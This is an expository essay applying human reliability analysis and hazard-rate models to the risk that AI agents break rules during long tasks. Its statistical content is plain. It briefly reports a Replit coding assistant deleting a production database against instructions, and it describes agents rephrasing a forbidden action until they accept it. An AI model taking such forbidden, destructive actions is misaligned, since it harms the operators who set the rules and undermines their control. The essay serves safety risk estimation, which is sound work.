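# Dependence between successive errors: what human reliability analysis offers for estimating rule violations by AI agents

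## What is being estimated, and where the methods come from

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a group of methods for identifying human failures in a technical system and estimating their probability. It grew out of work on weapons reliability in the 1950s, and most of its methods are now used in the nuclear industry. A recurring problem in HRA is dependence, the degree to which failing one task changes the probability of failing another. Reliability engineering, the wider discipline that deals with equipment failures, adds methods for describing how failure rates change with age. Both fields are relevant to the newer problem of estimating the risk that an AI agent will break a rule at some point during a long task. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by issuing one command after another.

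### Three questions about one run

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The work takes 400 steps, in which the agent reads files, writes scripts, runs them, inspects the results and corrects its mistakes. Throughout the work, a rule forbids the agent to alter or delete anything in the production database, the live one that customers use. Agents have broken such rules in practice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists among recent incidents a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

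A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, and a step is one action within it. A violation is an action that breaks a rule the agent was given, whether or not the task succeeds.

A manager deciding whether to allow such runs may want to know the chance of any violation if a single deletion would be a disaster. If each violation does a small amount of harm and the harms add up, e.g. when an agent opens customer records it has no need to see, the expected number of violations matters more. The manager may also want to know the chance that several safeguards all fail. For example, if a permission check screens each command, a second model reviews it, and the company keeps a backup, the company loses its records only if all three fail on the same occasion.

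Suppose further that each step has an average violation probability of 1 in 1,000 and that each safeguard fails 1 time in 100. These illustrative figures are not enough to calculate the answers, which also depend on how the failures are related. Two extreme assumptions give the following results.

| Question | Failures independent | Failures all occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any violation in 400 steps | about 33% | 0.1% |
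| Expected number of violations | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that all three safeguards fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |

If failures tend to cluster, an analyst who assumes independence will overstate the chance of at least one violation and understate, perhaps grossly, the chance that every safeguard fails. Clustering does not change the expected number of violations, which is the sum of the 400 probabilities. This holds only if the figure of 1 in 1,000 is an average over whole runs. If the figure comes from tests of isolated steps, and an early violation makes later ones more likely, the expected number also rises.

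### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980). The basic error probability, p, is the probability of failing a task considered in isolation from other tasks. The conditional error probability is the probability of failing a task given either failure or success on the preceding one. The joint error probability is the probability that two or more tasks all fail. For two tasks, it equals the first task's p multiplied by the second task's conditional error probability given failure on the first.

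Swain and Guttmann illustrate dependence with one person who calibrates two dissimilar gauges, with a 0.05 probability of error on each. Under zero dependence, the probability of an error on the second gauge is 0.05 whatever happened on the first, so the probability of errors on both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Under complete dependence, an error on the first gauge makes an error on the second certain, so the probability of errors on both is 0.05, twenty times as high.

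Where data exist, the estimate of p is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error. For an agent, every step may not be an opportunity. If only 60 of the 400 steps involve a database, dividing the violations of a database rule by 400 underestimates p by a factor of almost seven.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) separates demand probabilities (the chance that a device fails when called on to operate) from operating failure rates (the chance of failure per hour of running), which are used for equipment that runs continuously. It places human errors with the demand probabilities, counted per action. The hazard generalizes the hourly rate. It is the probability of failing at the next step, or in the next unit of time, given no failure so far, and it can change over time. In the "bathtub curve" of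 reliability engineering, the hazard is high for new equipment, low in mid-life and high again at wear-out.

Write h₁ for the hazard at the first step, h₂ for the hazard at the second, and so on. The chance of any violation in n steps is then

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

This formula does not depend on what happens after the first violation. If one deletion makes an agent far more likely to delete again, the expected number of violations rises, but the probability of at least one violation does not change. An estimate of how much one error raises the probability of the next therefore cannot, on its own, help predict whether a run will finish without a violation.

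Errors can also be divided into omissions and commissions. In an error of omission, a person fails to perform a task or part of one. In an error of commission, the person performs it incorrectly. Swain and Guttmann also count extraneous acts, acts out of sequence and acts at the wrong time as errors of commission. An agent breaks the rule "do not alter the production database" by commission and the rule "make a backup before each change" by omission. The distinction affects the calculation because the handbook assumes zero dependence for several errors of commission in a sequence of valve operations and often assumes higher levels of dependence for omissions.

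### Why reactor studies needed these probabilities

A probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant traces the sequences of events that could lead from, say, a broken pipe to a damaged core. At each point in a sequence, some function either succeeds or fails, and the analyst combines the probabilities of these outcomes along the sequence. Boring (2012) explains in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* that analysts can usually get the failure probability from engineering knowledge when the function belongs to a component, but must use human reliability analysis (HRA) when it depends on an operator. Typical failure probabilities for skilled actions lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

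Multiplying such numbers as if they were independent soon produces very small results. An NRC example covers the period 20 to 30 minutes after a reactor has lost its coolant, when the operators must open two valves. The analysts gave each operator a 0.1 probability of failing to see the need. They assumed that at least three people would be in the control room, so the probability that all of them would miss it was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A falling meter reading reduced this by another factor of ten. An alarm then gave the same three people a second chance, again with a 0.1 probability of failure each, which reduced the total to 1 in 10 million.

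The calculation assumes that three colleagues in one room, facing the same panels in the same emergency, would each overlook the problem independently. NRC advised scepticism towards any estimate below 1 in 100,000 and used this one only to conclude that the failure was improbable enough to drop from the analysis. Samanta and Mitra (1981) write in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* that assuming independence gives an "absurdly low" figure in many situations. They also cite Epler, whom they credit with the first article on dependent failures. Epler doubted that a calculation limited to random events was useful at all.

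### From Sandia to the reactor handbook

The best-known method of HRA is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain (1963) described it in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, a monograph for Sandia Corporation, which was a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission. He traced the method to a talk by his colleague L. W. Rook in early 1962. Rook had dealt with errors in industrial production, and Swain extended the approach to military operations. The procedure has five steps: define the system failure of interest, list the human operations related to it, predict an error rate for each operation, work out the effect of the errors on the system, and recommend changes. The analyst then repeats the calculation.

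For a single action, Swain multiplied success probabilities from a data bank. The probability was 0.9991 for a label of six or seven digits, 0.9997 for potentially ambiguous lettering and 0.9994 for print an eighth of an inch high. Their product is about 0.9982, so reading the label contributes roughly 2 errors in 1,000. According to the timeline in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), the technique also accounted for dependence between operators or tasks by 1967.

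The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) made dependence a public issue. Swain and Guttmann did its human reliability work. One of their cases concerned two valves that an operator had to reclose after a test. The procedure required him to handle the valves one at a time, but for convenience he might open both before testing and leave closing them until the end, and so forget both. The analysts put the probability of forgetting one valve at 1 in 100. The probability of forgetting both was therefore 1 in 10,000 if the errors were independent and 1 in 100 if they were completely dependent. The analysts used the geometric mean of these two figures (the square root of their product), 1 in 1,000.

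For two identical acts this geometric-mean rule amounts to

joint error probability = √(p² × p) = p^1.5.

The rule takes the geometric mean of the probabilities under independence (0.01) and complete dependence (1), so forgetting the first valve raises the probability of forgetting the second from 0.01 to 0.1. For more closely connected tasks, the analysts took the geometric mean of this result and 1. For a technician calibrating three amplifiers in a row, they judged the conditional probabilities directly instead of using the rule. They assigned 0.1 to a second miscalibration after the first, and 1 to a third after the first two.

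The rule is simple and needs no data on dependence, but nothing about human behaviour justifies choosing the geometric mean. Samanta and Mitra repeat the criticism that it is arbitrary, and add that the implausibly low lower bound makes the estimate too low. This problem gets worse as the number of acts increases. For n identical acts the two bounds are pⁿ and p, so their geometric mean is p raised to the power (n + 1)/2. With p = 0.01 and ten acts, this is 1 in 100 billion. The rule was meant to avoid such implausibly low estimates, so it is a poor starting point for runs of several hundred steps.

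Swain and Guttmann replaced it in their 1980 draft handbook with five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, which they said were easier to understand and gave somewhat higher failure estimates. The final version followed in 1983. Boring still called THERP the most widely used HRA method in 2012, and Yang and Park (2026) set out to revise the same five-level model in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

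Swain and Guttmann state that most of the error probabilities in the handbook are extrapolations from related data or their own judgment. This was acceptable for the reactor study, which needed results accurate only to about an order of magnitude. They also recommend the handbook's dependence model only when an analyst cannot count how often the second task fails after the first has failed. Nuclear accidents are too rare to provide many such counts, but an agent can attempt the same task a thousand times in a test environment, so there is less reason to rely on judgment when studying agents.

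### Human-error methods and AI agents

Some researchers already argue that AI agents fail in ways that resemble human error. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) takes the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve causes of human error known in safety work, and proposes a counterpart for each in agents built on generative models. Fatigue corresponds to a task that requires more context than the model can process, so the model stops using earlier instructions, including safety instructions. Distraction corresponds to material in the input that draws the model's attention away from its policies. Norms correspond to habits learned in training that conflict with workplace rules.

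Bellay and colleagues' discussion of recursion is the most relevant to long runs. An agent reads its own output, and it may correctly reject a forbidden action, rephrase essentially the same action several times, and eventually accept one of the versions. A refusal at step 90 is then weak evidence that it will refuse at step 140. They illustrate this mechanism with examples but give no probabilities for any of the twelve causes. They recommend applying to agents what safety engineers call the system approach, which treats individual errors as inevitable and concentrates on the interfaces and controls around the individual.

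Hildebrandt's *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* connects the two fields in the opposite direction, considering language models as assistants to analysts who study human operators. A web search found no published work that assigns THERP's levels of dependence to an agent's successive actions. Doing so is a new application, and the levels are not based on evidence about agents.

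### Three views of where the risk comes from

Suppose the agent in the database migration deletes one table at step 250 and another at step 260. One explanation is how much work the agent has done. Each step is another opportunity to fail, and the hazard (the chance of failure at a given step) may rise or fall during the run, as a machine's does with age.

Another explanation is that the first deletion itself made the second more likely, perhaps because the agent now had damage to repair or took its own earlier command as a precedent. This would be direct dependence, in which the outcome of one task itself changes the probability of failing a later one. NRC (2021) defines dependency between human actions similarly, as the impact of success or failure in one action on the performance of later ones.

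The two deletions may also have a common cause. If a configuration file wrongly labels the production database as a test copy, the label leads to both deletions, and the first does not cause the second. This is indirect dependence, in which tasks fail together because of a common influence such as stress or a misleading procedure. A log of the two deletions is compatible with all three explanations. To tell them apart, an investigator needs runs that differ only in length, only in whether an earlier violation occurred, or only in the conditions that all steps share.

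## Elapsed work as the cause: constant rates, bathtub curves and wear-out

If risk depends only on how far a run has gone, an analyst can estimate it from the number of steps, without knowing what the agent did earlier. In the simplest version, every step has the same hazard, p, and the general formula for the chance of any violation in n steps becomes

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.001 and n = 500, this is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

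Under a constant rate, every step has the same probability p of a violation. With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one violation reaches 50% after about 693 steps. A company that accepts a 1% chance per run could allow only 10 steps. For a run of 500 steps, it would need a p of about 1 in 50,000. A clean record does not lower the risk in later steps. After 400 steps without a violation, the chance of at least one in the next 100 is 9.5%, the same as it was for the first 100.

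Real steps differ in hazard, since an agent cannot delete a table by reading a file. The general formula allows each step its own hazard, and THERP multiplies in the same way for the steps of a written procedure, which it usually treats as independent. When the hazards are small, the chance of any violation is close to 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards over the run (the cumulative hazard). The order of the risky steps does not affect the total, but it matters to someone who wants to predict an agent's behavior in long runs from tests on short ones.

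### Ord's half-life for AI agents

The best-known use of a constant rate for agents concerns success at tasks, not obedience to rules. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) reinterprets data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and measured each task's length by how long people took to complete it. For each model, METR estimated the task length at which the success rate would be 50%. This was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. For a success rate of 80%, it was 15 minutes.

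Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines exponentially with task length, and the 59 minutes at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds half the time are its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model predicts 80% success at ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 of the half-life, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord considered METR's figure of 15 minutes close enough, given the noise in the data. For 99% success, the predicted length is about a seventieth of the half-life, or less than one minute.

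His explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, the agents he studied were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would lower that to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

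Ord acknowledged that he had not made a formal statistical comparison between his curve and METR's, and that he did not know whether the pattern would hold for other sets of tasks. He added that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. An average over such tasks looks like a falling hazard even if the hazard within each task is constant, and pooling people of different abilities could have the same effect on the human curve. In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant rate in favour of a falling one in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve drawn across tasks cannot establish how the hazard changes within one.

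Ord's assumption that every subtask must succeed applies better to violations than to task success. An agent that writes a faulty script at step 90 may repair it at step 95 and still complete the task, but a run is by definition free of violations only if every step is. Whether the hazard is constant is still unknown, but logs make this easier to investigate. METR's data give one outcome per attempt, whereas a log can show the step at which a violation occurred. An investigator can therefore estimate the hazard at step 200 by dividing the number of runs whose first violation came at that step by the number that reached it without a violation. This rate would be per step, so Ord's half-lives, which are in human minutes, cannot be converted into it without further data.

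### The bathtub curve and the Weibull hazard

Reliability engineers have long used a constant failure rate for only part of a product's life. The bathtub curve has three phases, each with its own physical cause of failure. Early failures come from manufacturing defects and blunders, and the hazard falls as the defective units fail and leave a sounder group behind. Manufacturers "burn in" products for this reason, running them before sale so that weak units fail in the factory. In the middle phase the hazard is constant, and failures come from chance events in which the stress on a part exceeds its strength, as when a goose flies into a jet engine. Eventually fatigue or loss of material weakens the parts, and the hazard rises.

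The usual formula for a changing hazard comes from the Weibull distribution. The chance of reaching step t without a violation is exp(−(t/s)^κ), and the hazard at that step is approximately

h(t) = (κ/s) × (t/s)^(κ−1).

The scale s is the number of steps by which 63% of runs have had a violation. The hazard falls when the shape κ is below 1, stays constant when κ is 1, and rises when κ is above 1. With κ = 2 and s = 707, for example, the hazard at step 500 is (2/707) × (500/707) = 0.002, twice the constant rate used above. A single Weibull curve cannot first fall and then rise, so an analyst has to combine several to model a full bathtub curve.

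The table compares three shapes, with s chosen in each case so that the chance of a violation within 500 steps is 39%.

| | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard at step 5 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| Hazard at step 50 | 0.16% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Hazard at step 500 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Chance of any violation in 50 steps | 15% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of any violation in 500 steps | 39% | 39% | 39% |
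| Chance of any violation in 1,000 steps | 51% | 63% | 86% |

Suppose a developer tests an agent for 50 steps at a time and sees a violation in 5% of runs. The forecast for 500 steps is 15% if κ is 0.5, 40% if κ is 1 and 99% if κ is 2. More 50-step tests would make the 5% estimate more precise, but they would show the shape only over those 50 steps. The developer needs some runs about as long as the agent's runs in actual use.

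### How often equipment follows the curve

Nowlan and Heap's 1978 study of airline maintenance did much to discredit the bathtub curve as a general law. Engineers once believed that all equipment wears out. When United Airlines lengthened the intervals between overhauls, it plotted hazard curves for many components to check that reliability was not suffering. For one engine used on the Boeing 737, 69.2% of units survived to 1,000 hours and 63.9% to 1,200 hours. An engine that had reached 1,000 hours therefore had a 0.053/0.692 = 7.7% chance of failing in the next 200. The components fell into six patterns, and the last three share a row in the table.

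| Hazard as the component ages | Share of components |
|---|---|
| High at first, then flat or slowly rising, then wear-out (the bathtub) | 4% |
| Flat or slowly rising, then wear-out | 2% |
| Slowly rising, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| No wear-out: low at first and soon constant; constant throughout; or high at first and then constant or nearly so | 89% |

Wear-out was typical of simple items such as tyres and brake pads. A complex item can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so its failures are spread out and no wear-out age is visible. Overhauling such an item at a fixed age did little good, and in many cases it raised the overall failure rate because freshly overhauled equipment had early failures again. According to Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, United's work and two later studies, one by the Navy, found the bathtub curve in only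 3–4% of the equipment sampled.

Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003) argue in *A critical look at the bathtub curve* that a hazard in practice is unlikely to be decreasing near age zero, and they advise great care in using the curve to justify burn-in. The Weibull formula shows the difficulty, since its hazard grows without limit as t approaches zero when κ is below 1. The same doubt applies to agents. In the database migration, the agent would probably begin by reading instructions and files, and it cannot delete a production table before it has connected to the production database. For a rule against deleting production tables, the hazard should therefore start near zero and rise once the agent has access, however the hazard changes later.

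These studies give some support to a constant rate as a first guess for agents, because an agent with many rules to break and many ways of breaking them is more like an engine than a tyre. But this is only an analogy, and even in the airline data, many of the components that showed no wear-out had a different hazard at the start than later.

### People and the time to a first error

Human reliability researchers applied the same methods to people early on. In *Quantifying Human Performance for Reliability Analysis of Systems*, Askren and Regulinski (1969) had 51 students and Air Force personnel watch a circle of twenty lights for 30 minutes. The lights flashed in turn, about one per second, and participants pressed a switch whenever one failed to flash. The researchers recorded how long each person took to make a first error, either by missing a failed light or by reporting one that had not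 failed. They preferred this measure for errors that are critical the first time they occur, and recommended the average time between errors for less critical ones.

The error rate was not constant. A statistical test rejected the exponential distribution, which a constant rate requires, while a Weibull distribution fitted with a shape of 0.7 and a scale of about 268 seconds. The Weibull gives a 70% chance of no error in the first minute, compared with 83% for a constant rate with the same average time to first error (316 seconds). Under the Weibull, the hazard after ten minutes is half the hazard after one minute.

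The overall hazard could have fallen even if no individual's hazard changed. Each participant contributed one first error, and the less attentive people probably made theirs early, leaving more attentive people in the count. Participants also practised for two minutes beforehand to reduce errors from initial learning, so the result may not apply well to people starting an unfamiliar task.

Kelly and Boring reject the idea that people have a break-in period, a usable life and a wear-out period. They instead compare the bathtub curve to a working day, in which a person needs time to warm up, works well for some hours and then tires. Their version is more useful for agents, because only the agent's working state could age during a run, not the underlying model.

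### What could produce each part in an agent

Applying the bathtub curve to an agent's violations is new, and the causes proposed here are hypotheses. Early violations could come from misread instructions. An agent might take "do not alter the production database" to cover only the customer table, and break the rule as soon as the work reaches another table. Suppose that one run in ten starts with such a misreading and has a hazard of 1 in 50 per step, while the other nine have a hazard of 1 in 2,000. The average hazard at the first step is about 1 in 400. Among runs with no violation after 200 steps, it is about 1 in 1,850, because nearly all the misread runs have already had a violation. The average falls by more than three-quarters although the hazard within each run never changes. An operator who could identify the misread runs would benefit more from stopping them than from knowing the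 average curve.

The flat middle could come from chance events in the work, such as an ambiguous file name or a command that does more than the agent expected. If these events are spread evenly over the run, a constant rate describes them well. In a migration they may cluster, since the dangerous commands tend to come when the agent moves the data. The hazard would then peak during that phase, which an analyst might mistake for wear-out.

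Late in a run, the most likely cause is the growing context, all the text that the model must take into account at each step. Bellay and colleagues used a task whose context exceeds what the model can process as their counterpart to fatigue. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. They fed ten memory systems a series of conversations containing facts and tested at intervals whether the agent could still recall the facts. Most of their tests covered 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens (word fragments) of text. The models' weights, the numbers set by training, stayed the same throughout.

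Recall generally declined, for different reasons in different systems. With GPT-4o mini as the model, a memory system that repeatedly summarised its own contents had lost 88% of the tested facts by the end. A simple system that stored the full text and searched it lost none, but its accuracy on those facts still fell by 37 percentage points as similar entries accumulated and crowded out the right ones. In such cases the agent seldom declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. Replacing the model partway through also caused some memories to lose facts. Those losses occur suddenly on a particular date, so a smooth curve of hazard against age would misrepresent them.

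Zhu and colleagues measured recall and did not test whether agents followed rules. An agent can also forget a rule stated at the start, so their results make late violations plausible, but it might forget a customer's budget and still remember a prohibition that its operator repeats at every step. A long context can also cause errors before much work has elapsed. Zhao found that longer lists in the prompt lowered accuracy on the very first steps. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes to predict how much longer an agent will stay reliable from signs such as slower responses, using a survival model in which each sign raises or lowers the hazard. Its survival curves are hypotheses and are not based on failure data.

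### Software ageing and the fresh start

Software is a closer comparison than machinery because it can age without any part wearing out. Trivedi (2021) defines an ageing-related bug as a fault that causes errors to accumulate in a program or its surroundings, making failures more frequent or performance worse. A typical example is a memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves, for one mathematical model, that the failure rate settles to a constant when nothing leaks and increases as leaks accumulate.

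A Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud on 25 February 1991, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and a small inaccuracy in converting the count produced a timing error that grew in proportion to the time since the last restart. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) records that the system had been running for over 100 hours. A restart would have reset the clock and taken 60 to 90 seconds. Four days before the attack, the Patriot project office had warned users about "very long runtimes" without saying how long was too long.

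The remedy is called rejuvenation, which Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) define in *Software rejuvenation* as ending a program gracefully and restarting it at once in a clean internal state. The equivalent for an agent is to close the context and continue the task in a new one. Whether this reduces violations depends on the shape of the hazard. In each of the three cases in the earlier table, the chance of a violation in 500 steps is 39%. If the work is divided into five contexts of 100 steps, and each restart returns the hazard to its starting value, that chance falls to about 10% for κ = 2 and stays at 39% for κ = 1. It rises to 67% for κ = 0.5 because, as with the airlines' overhauls, each restart puts the agent back in the dangerous early period.

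The calculation assumes a complete reset, which an agent rarely gets. A new context removes accumulated text, but the scripts and configuration files the agent wrote earlier remain, along with any mistakes in them. The agent also needs a note on what it has done so far, and if the note omits the rule about the production database, the new context may start with a higher hazard than the old one ever had. A κ below 1 in pooled data does not by itself show that restarts are harmful. If the hazard appears to fall only because some tasks are riskier than others, restarting the agent on the same task does not change its hazard. But if it falls because some runs begin with a misreading, the agent could misread again each time it restarts.

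## The previous error as the cause: THERP's five levels of dependence

Hazard curves stop at an agent's first violation. THERP's dependence model covers what follows an error by giving the probability that a person who has just failed one task will also fail the next. The model does not include how long the work has lasted.

Swain and Guttmann mention three ways in which a failure can affect the next task. It may set off an alarm that makes the operator more careful, it may make him anxious enough to err again, or it may make the next task harder. In principle, such direct dependence differs from dependence due to a common cause, such as stress, but they did not separate the two in practice. They argued that an error affects a person's next action mostly through his reaction to it, so in a sense almost all dependence between human actions has a common cause. A level of dependence in THERP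 therefore describes how strongly two outcomes are associated, whatever the reason. If an analyst assigned high dependence to two deletions by an agent, that would not mean the first deletion caused the second.

### The equations

Let p be the basic error probability of the second task. After a failure on the first task, the probability of failing the second is

a + (1 − a)p,

where a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. Swain and Guttmann wrote a separate equation for each of five values of a, and Yang and Park combined them into this formula. A matching set of equations gives the probability of success after a success, with q = 1 − p as the basic probability of success.

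| Level | a | Failure after a failure | The same for p = 0.003 | Success after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | p | 0.003 | q |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.053 | (1 + 19q)/20 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.145 | (1 + 6q)/7 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + p)/2 | 0.502 | (1 + q)/2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One way to read the formula is that the second outcome copies the first on a fraction a of occasions, and on the others the operator performs the second task as if the first had never happened. After a failure on the first task, a second failure can come from copying, with probability a, or from an independent error, with probability (1 − a)p. After a success on the first task, only the independent error is possible, so the probability of failing the second drops from p to (1 − a)p.

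When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on a. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) allows analysts to use 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 for the three intermediate levels whenever p is 0.01 or less. A previous failure therefore multiplies the probability of a rare error far more than that of a common one. Low dependence makes an error about 6 times as likely if p is 0.01, and about 500 times as likely if p is 0.0001.

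Swain and Guttmann considered this an advantage. They had little confidence in very low estimates, and even low dependence keeps the product of two such estimates from being implausibly small. An analyst who has measured an agent's violation rate over many thousands of steps has less reason to distrust a low estimate, and would need evidence that one violation makes the next 500 times as likely.

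### Three tasks in a row

The handbook works through an example with three tasks, whose basic error probabilities are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. Swain and Guttmann assume low dependence between the first and second tasks and high dependence between the second and third. The probabilities along the path on which everything fails are then:

- first task: 0.001
- second task, after failing the first: (1 + 19 × 0.003)/20 = 0.05285
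- third task, after failing the second: (1 + 0.005)/2 = 0.5025

With dependence, the product of the three error probabilities is 0.00002656, or about 2.7 in 100,000. Under independence, it would be 0.001 × 0.003 × 0.005, or 1.5 in 100 million, which the authors call "unbelievably low" for most human activities. Dependence raises the estimate by a factor of almost 1,800.

Dependence also makes success on all three tasks more likely. The probability is 0.999 × 0.99715 × 0.9975 = 0.9937, compared with 0.9910 under independence, so the chance of at least one error falls from 0.90% to 0.63%.

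Some of this fall comes from errors clustering together, and some from an undesirable property of the equations, which move each task's overall error rate towards that of the task before it. If both tasks have the same p, the second still fails with probability p overall, but if the first has a lower p, the second's overall error rate falls below its own p.

In another of the handbook's examples, an operator restores three valves after maintenance, and the system works if the third valve and at least one of the other two work. Each valve also has a 0.001 chance of an equipment fault. If the operator has a 0.01 chance of error on every valve, high dependence raises the probability of system failure from 0.011 to 0.014. If his chance of error on the third valve is 0.05 instead, high dependence lowers that probability from 0.051 to 0.038 (0.033 without the handbook's rounding). This happens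 because the operator has usually just succeeded on an easier valve, and the success equation then halves his chance of error on the harder one.

The order of the tasks also matters when their p values differ. Under high dependence, a task with a p of 0.01 followed by one with a p of 0.001 gives a joint error probability of 0.005. In the opposite order, the joint probability is 0.0005.

Swain and Guttmann note that the basic probabilities in a dependence problem are usually equal or differ by a factor of less than 3, but they consider the equations valid even for much larger differences. This is doubtful. Suppose an agent reads a harmless file, with no chance of a violation, and then issues a command with a 0.01 chance of deleting production data. Under high dependence, the equations cut that chance to 0.005, although reading the file does not make the command safer. Analysts who apply the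 equations to agents should therefore link only steps that offer similar opportunities for the same violation.

### How an analyst chooses a level

Bell and Swain recommend that the analyst first check the two ends of the scale, zero dependence (the two actions are totally unrelated) and complete dependence (one failure makes the other certain). If neither applies, the analyst chooses low dependence when the situation is much closer to zero, high when it is very close to complete, and moderate when they cannot say. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate how often the effects of complete dependence would appear and take the nearest level.

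According to Swain and Guttmann, analysts should choose a higher level of dependence when tasks are closer together in time and space, or more closely related in function. When different people perform the tasks, dependence also increases with their similarity in status, training and responsibility. Dependence between a worker and a checker raises problems of its own. A very low joint error probability is a reason to reconsider the chosen level.

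When two levels of dependence seem equally suitable, THERP's advice is to choose the higher. This is cautious if harm requires every task to fail, but optimistic if a single failure is enough, because a higher level raises the estimated probability that every task succeeds. A manager estimating the chance of any deletion during a migration should therefore not follow this advice.

Functional relatedness depends on how the operator sees the work, and the handbook has no detailed rules for judging it. In one of its examples, an operator normally turns two valve switches together, one with each hand. If he remembers one, he will remember the other, so dependence is complete for errors of omission. It is normally complete for errors of commission too if both switches turn clockwise. If they turn in opposite directions, the analyst has to estimate errors of commission in some other way.

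Bell and Swain make the same distinction for four switches that an operator must use after a small leak of reactor coolant. They assume that the operator will remember or forget all four together. They consider him unlikely to reach for the wrong switch on the first three. The fourth has a similar switch directly to its right, so they give it a separate probability of a selection error.

A more familiar example in the handbook is a person checking his own tax return. If he adds up a column of figures again in the same direction, dependence between the work and the check is high. If he adds upwards instead of downwards, dependence is low but not zero, because he may again misread a badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits a day and starts afresh, his new arithmetic is essentially independent of the old. But he is likely to interpret an ambiguous instruction as he did before, so dependence for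 errors of interpretation remains high or complete.

For an agent restarted in a new context, an analyst would likewise need one level of dependence for slips, such as a mistyped table name, and a higher one for misreadings of an ambiguous rule. The other guidelines also have plausible equivalents, since steps can be close together in a run, concern the same database or belong to the same script. Applying the guidelines to agents is new, and nobody has shown that these equivalents predict dependence in agents.

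### What the model leaves out

THERP assumes that only the immediately preceding task affects the next one. In the example with three tasks, an operator who fails the first and succeeds on the second has a 0.0025 chance of failing the third, the same as if he had made no error. Swain and Guttmann admitted that this assumption was not entirely valid, but they considered a finer model unwarranted while estimates of the basic probabilities were so uncertain.

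This simplification is more serious for agents. If an agent deletes one table at step 250 and another at step 260, with no violation in between, the model treats the second deletion as unaffected by the first. But the first deletion is still in the agent's context, and the agent may be trying to repair the damage. The analyst could avoid this by counting only deletion commands as tasks, which would make the two deletions adjacent, but the estimate would then depend on how the analyst divided up the run.

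The model also covers only positive dependence, in which one failure makes another more likely. Dependence can also be negative, as people often take extra care after a mistake or grow careless after a success. Swain and Guttmann left out negative dependence because they thought it relatively rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a nuclear plant, and Bell and Swain tell analysts who suspect it to estimate its effects directly. An agent that receives an error message after a forbidden command might likewise become more careful. If p is 0.001, negative dependence could lower the probability of a second violation by at most 0.001, whereas positive dependence could raise it to 1. Leaving out negative dependence therefore causes only a small absolute error in that probability, though it would hide that a warning had worked.

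THERP's usual assumption of zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure applies only if the operator has started the task and is using the written instructions. An operator who forgets to start omits every step, so the omissions are completely dependent.

Under this convention, if an agent followed a written plan for a migration, an analyst would treat the steps as independent and could use the formulas for elapsed work. The convention is harder to defend for an agent that decides each step from the results of the last, because such an agent has no fixed instructions to bring it back on course after an error.

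### Why 5%, 15% and 50%

Swain and Guttmann chose the three intermediate values partly by rejecting two alternatives. One was a logarithmic scale, on which the probability of a second failure is p^(3/4) for low dependence, p^(1/2) for moderate and p^(1/4) for high. Its moderate level is the same as the geometric-mean rule of the Reactor Safety Study. The other divided the distance between p and 1 into four roughly equal parts. The table compares the probabilities of a second failure when p is 0.003.

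| Scale | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.23 |
| Equal quarters | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Handbook | 0.053 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

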